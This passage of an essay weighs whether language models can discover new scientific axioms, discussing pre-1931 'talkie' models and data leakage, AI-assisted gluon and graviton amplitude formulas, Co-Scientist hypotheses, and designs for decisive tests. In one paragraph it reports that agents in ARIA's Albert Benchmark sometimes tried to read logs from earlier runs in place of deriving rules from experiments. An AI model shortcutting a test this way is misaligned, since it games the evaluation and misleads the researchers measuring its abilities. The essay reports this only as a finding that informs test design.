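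The elevator prompt is the more interesting part of the experiment, because Hla described in words the scene that Zahavy says Einstein had to simulate. A model given this prompt needs only to infer the principle from the scene. If it failed, Zahavy could cite this as support for his view that the step from simulation to axiom is the bottleneck. But a failure might also mean that a description is no substitute for a simulation, or that the model was too weak to follow any difficult argument in physics. A success would suggest that a description is enough, unless the wording of the prompt revealed the answer. The training text was also too old, because it stopped in 1899 and Einstein relied on special relativity, which dates from 1905. The model would have to arrive at that theory first.

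Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used a later cutoff. They trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. It was the largest model of this kind that they knew of in April 2026. They chose the date because American copyright on works from 1930 has expired. The model can't be used to test whether a language model could discover general relativity, because newspapers were already reporting the theory in 1919. The developers suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and the patents for the helicopter and the photocopier, but have not reported trying to get the model to rediscover any of them.

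Their work is most useful for showing how hard it is to keep later knowledge out of the training text. A scanned book may carry the wrong date, or a recent editor may have added an introduction to an old text. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of the model still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight model contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. One footnote mentioning curved spacetime might give the answer away, so a rediscovery of relativity by a model like this would prove little unless the developers could show that no later physics had got in.

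Leakage can also happen after the main training. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias from the period to teach their model to hold conversations, but then had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its answers. They also trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this gave the model some modern habits. After such training, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists, like a magazine website. A modern judge could do more damage in a test of rediscovery, because it might reward ideas in physics that are now known to be correct.

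Cleaner text is also hard to obtain. Everything in the collection had to be scanned from paper, and scanning software makes many errors. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on the same texts typed out by people. Removing obvious errors raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning systems based on language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

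The 1930 model can make limited use of ideas absent from its training text. Levine and colleagues gave several short programs in Python, a language from 1991, to models trained on the old text and asked them to write new ones, with a hundred attempts per problem. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This required the idea of an inverse but not a new concept.

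Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design and the same amount of computing, but trained on text from the web. Comparing the two models helps explain why the old one fails. If the old model can't find general relativity, and the twin can't work through the theory's equations despite being trained on text about it, the failure reflects the size of the model rather than the limits of its training text. A model of 13 billion weights with little training in reasoning would very probably fail in this way. Levine and colleagues hope to build a historical model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, but even ChatGPT made elementary mistakes in physics despite being trained on countless modern accounts of it.

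A small model's failure is almost no evidence that language models are structurally incapable of making the leap to new axioms. Before the main test, developers should check that a historical model can do the physics of its own time, for instance by giving it university exams from the 1900s. If it failed those, nobody could expect it to improve on Newton. If it passed them and could also do long calculations with tensors, its failure to propose the equivalence principle would be worth explaining. Nobody has yet built such a model. By contrast, a small model's success would be striking if the developers could rule out leakage.

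### New formulas in physics

Current models can do advanced physics and have begun to contribute new results. In February 2026, a group of physicists published a formula they had found with GPT-5.2 Pro. It gives an amplitude for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. An amplitude is a number whose squared size determines how likely particles are to interact in a particular way. The formula applies when one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity, which describes how a particle's spin is oriented relative to its motion. Textbook arguments suggest that such "single-minus" amplitudes are zero in the simplest approximation.

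Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner of Cambridge and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study suspected that the textbooks were wrong. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, Guevara had worked out an extremely complicated expression for the amplitudes, but the group could not simplify it. An earlier version of ChatGPT could not help. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a simple formula, and a stronger model inside OpenAI proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then checked the result by hand for a week. Strominger wasn't sure he could have solved the problem without unlimited time.

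The physicists posed the problem, suspected that the amplitudes existed and supplied the complicated expression. The models found the simple formula and proved it. Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, described this as an example of what language models do best, finding structure in complicated symbolic expressions. It added that the main physical result, that the amplitude is not zero, would have been interesting even without the simple formula. On that reading, the surprising idea came from the physicists, and the model's formula made it usable.

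GPT-5.2 Pro did more of the work on a follow-up paper about gravitons. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that the physicists gave the model their gluon paper and asked it to construct the corresponding amplitudes for gravity. The model solved the problem and wrote a first draft of the paper. It used the directed matrix-tree theorem, which converts a sum over branching networks into a single determinant. Such sums quickly become enormous, since there are 100 million ways to join ten labelled points into a tree. OpenAI called the technique surprising, so the model seems to have found a method the physicists had not suggested.

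Neither result changed a premise of physics. The textbook argument assumes that the particles move in generic directions, so it doesn't apply when their momenta line up in a special way called the half-collinear regime. Dropping this assumption corrects an inference within quantum field theory without changing the theory's axioms. The error resembles the one in Grossmann's 1913 calculation, where a hidden assumption about static fields made a correct equation look wrong. The physicists also suspected the error before the model became involved. OpenAI presents the graviton formula as a small step towards reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity, but that would probably need new axioms, and the formula introduces none.

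The history of the gluon problem shows that a model's failure does not prove a structural limit. Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that ChatGPT "just fumbled" when the group gave it the expression in the spring of 2025. Within a year, a newer model had solved the problem.

### Hypotheses that reached the laboratory

Models have come closer to generating new hypotheses in biology. Celik and Al-Hashimi say the limit Zahavy proposes is still under debate, because experiments have since confirmed selected predictions from Co-Scientist's hypotheses. Co-Scientist is a Google system in which several copies of a language model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In one project, it suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of these slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. This was mostly selection, since both the drugs and the disease were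 already known.

In another project, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of parasitic DNA come to be in many different species of bacteria. The DNA builds its own protein shell but needs a tail from a virus to get into a cell. The group had already found, but not yet published, that the shells can take tails from different viruses, which lets the DNA enter different bacteria. Given some background, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days.

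By the definition in Zahavy's January paper, this appears to be an abduction of the kind he says language models cannot perform. The explanation gives a cause, and it is a new Rule because it makes a general claim about how the DNA spreads. The system reached it without simulating any physical experience. However, the system had access to an earlier paper by the same group that contained part of the idea, and Penadés's team had chosen the question and already knew that it had an interesting answer. The hypothesis also leaves the principles of biology unchanged. To exclude such cases, Zahavy has to limit his claim to the basic premises of a theory rather than new rules in general. That would fit his example of Einstein, but it would make the claim much narrower than saying that generative AI lacks abduction.

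Comparing ideas by expert ratings is easier than testing them in the laboratory, but less reliable. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than a hundred language-technology researchers for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Reviewers who did not know the source of each proposal rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, and perhaps slightly less feasible. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over a hundred hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal. When reviewers judged the finished work, scores dropped much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones.

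So an idea can look original when it is proposed and turn out to be worth little. An idea can also look weak and turn out to be important, which matters more for Zahavy's question. A panel in 1907 might have given the equivalence principle a poor score, since it led to no measurement that anyone could make at the time and addressed a coincidence that most physicists were content to leave unexplained. Experts give high ratings to proposals they can already recognise as good, and a new axiom may not be one of them.

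### What a decisive test would need

Leakage and weak models limit historical tests, and when strong models make discoveries, it is unclear how much the physicists contributed. Tests in invented worlds partly avoid both problems. Programmers make up the laws, so no textbook contains them, and researchers can use the most capable models available. ARIA (2026), a British government research funding agency, has tested agents this way. In its Albert Benchmark, an agent investigates a hidden simulator with a fixed set of tools until it submits an answer or runs out of time.

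ARIA found a new form of leakage, in which agents that could see logs from earlier runs sometimes tried to read them instead of working out the rules from new experiments. The agents in *DiscoverPhysics* explored worlds with altered gravity, but they could still use textbook principles such as Gauss's law, which held there. A world that tests for new axioms must differ from ours in its basic concepts, not only in its formulas.

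It should also begin with a theory that works. Suppose that in an invented world, the time a sliding object takes to stop always equals the time it takes to cool. The accepted theory treats motion and heat as separate and lists the equality as a fact about materials, so it predicts every available measurement correctly. But slowing and cooling are in fact effects of a single process, which has consequences in a region the agent cannot yet visit. An agent that left the equality unexplained would do well on the existing data but badly in the new region, while one that asked why the two times were equal might predict what happens there. The researchers would have to avoid mentioning the equality, since the agent, like Einstein, should have to notice without help what needs explaining.

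The agent should have to choose one theory and commit to predictions before anyone opens the new region. If it offers a thousand theories and a physicist picks the good one, the physicist has narrowed down the endless supply of hypotheses, which is the step Frankfurt thought abduction could not explain. For the same reason, researchers should report how often an agent succeeds, not only its best attempt. ARIA reports the best of three runs in each world of its Albert Benchmark, but uses 50 attempts in another benchmark to measure how much the results vary.

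People should take the test too. Almost every physicist alive in 1907 knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, but only Einstein is known to have drawn the equivalence principle from that fact. If trained physicists nearly always failed in the invented world, a model's failure would not show a limitation specific to language models. If many physicists succeeded and the best models never did, even with plenty of time and computing, Zahavy would have much stronger evidence than he has now. He would still need the comparison between models with and without a simulator to show that the models failed because they lacked simulated experience.

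Collins would object that an invented world is still a closed space, in which the programmers have decided in advance what there is to find. Only a test in new physics would fully avoid this objection. A model would have to propose a basic principle that physicists had not considered, and experiments would have to confirm a prediction that follows from it and from no existing theory. Confirmation could take a long time. Einstein waited twelve years after 1907 for Eddington's measurements of starlight. A single success would show that a language model can make the leap. Failure would be much harder to interpret, because physicists have spent about a century looking for a theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics and have not found one.
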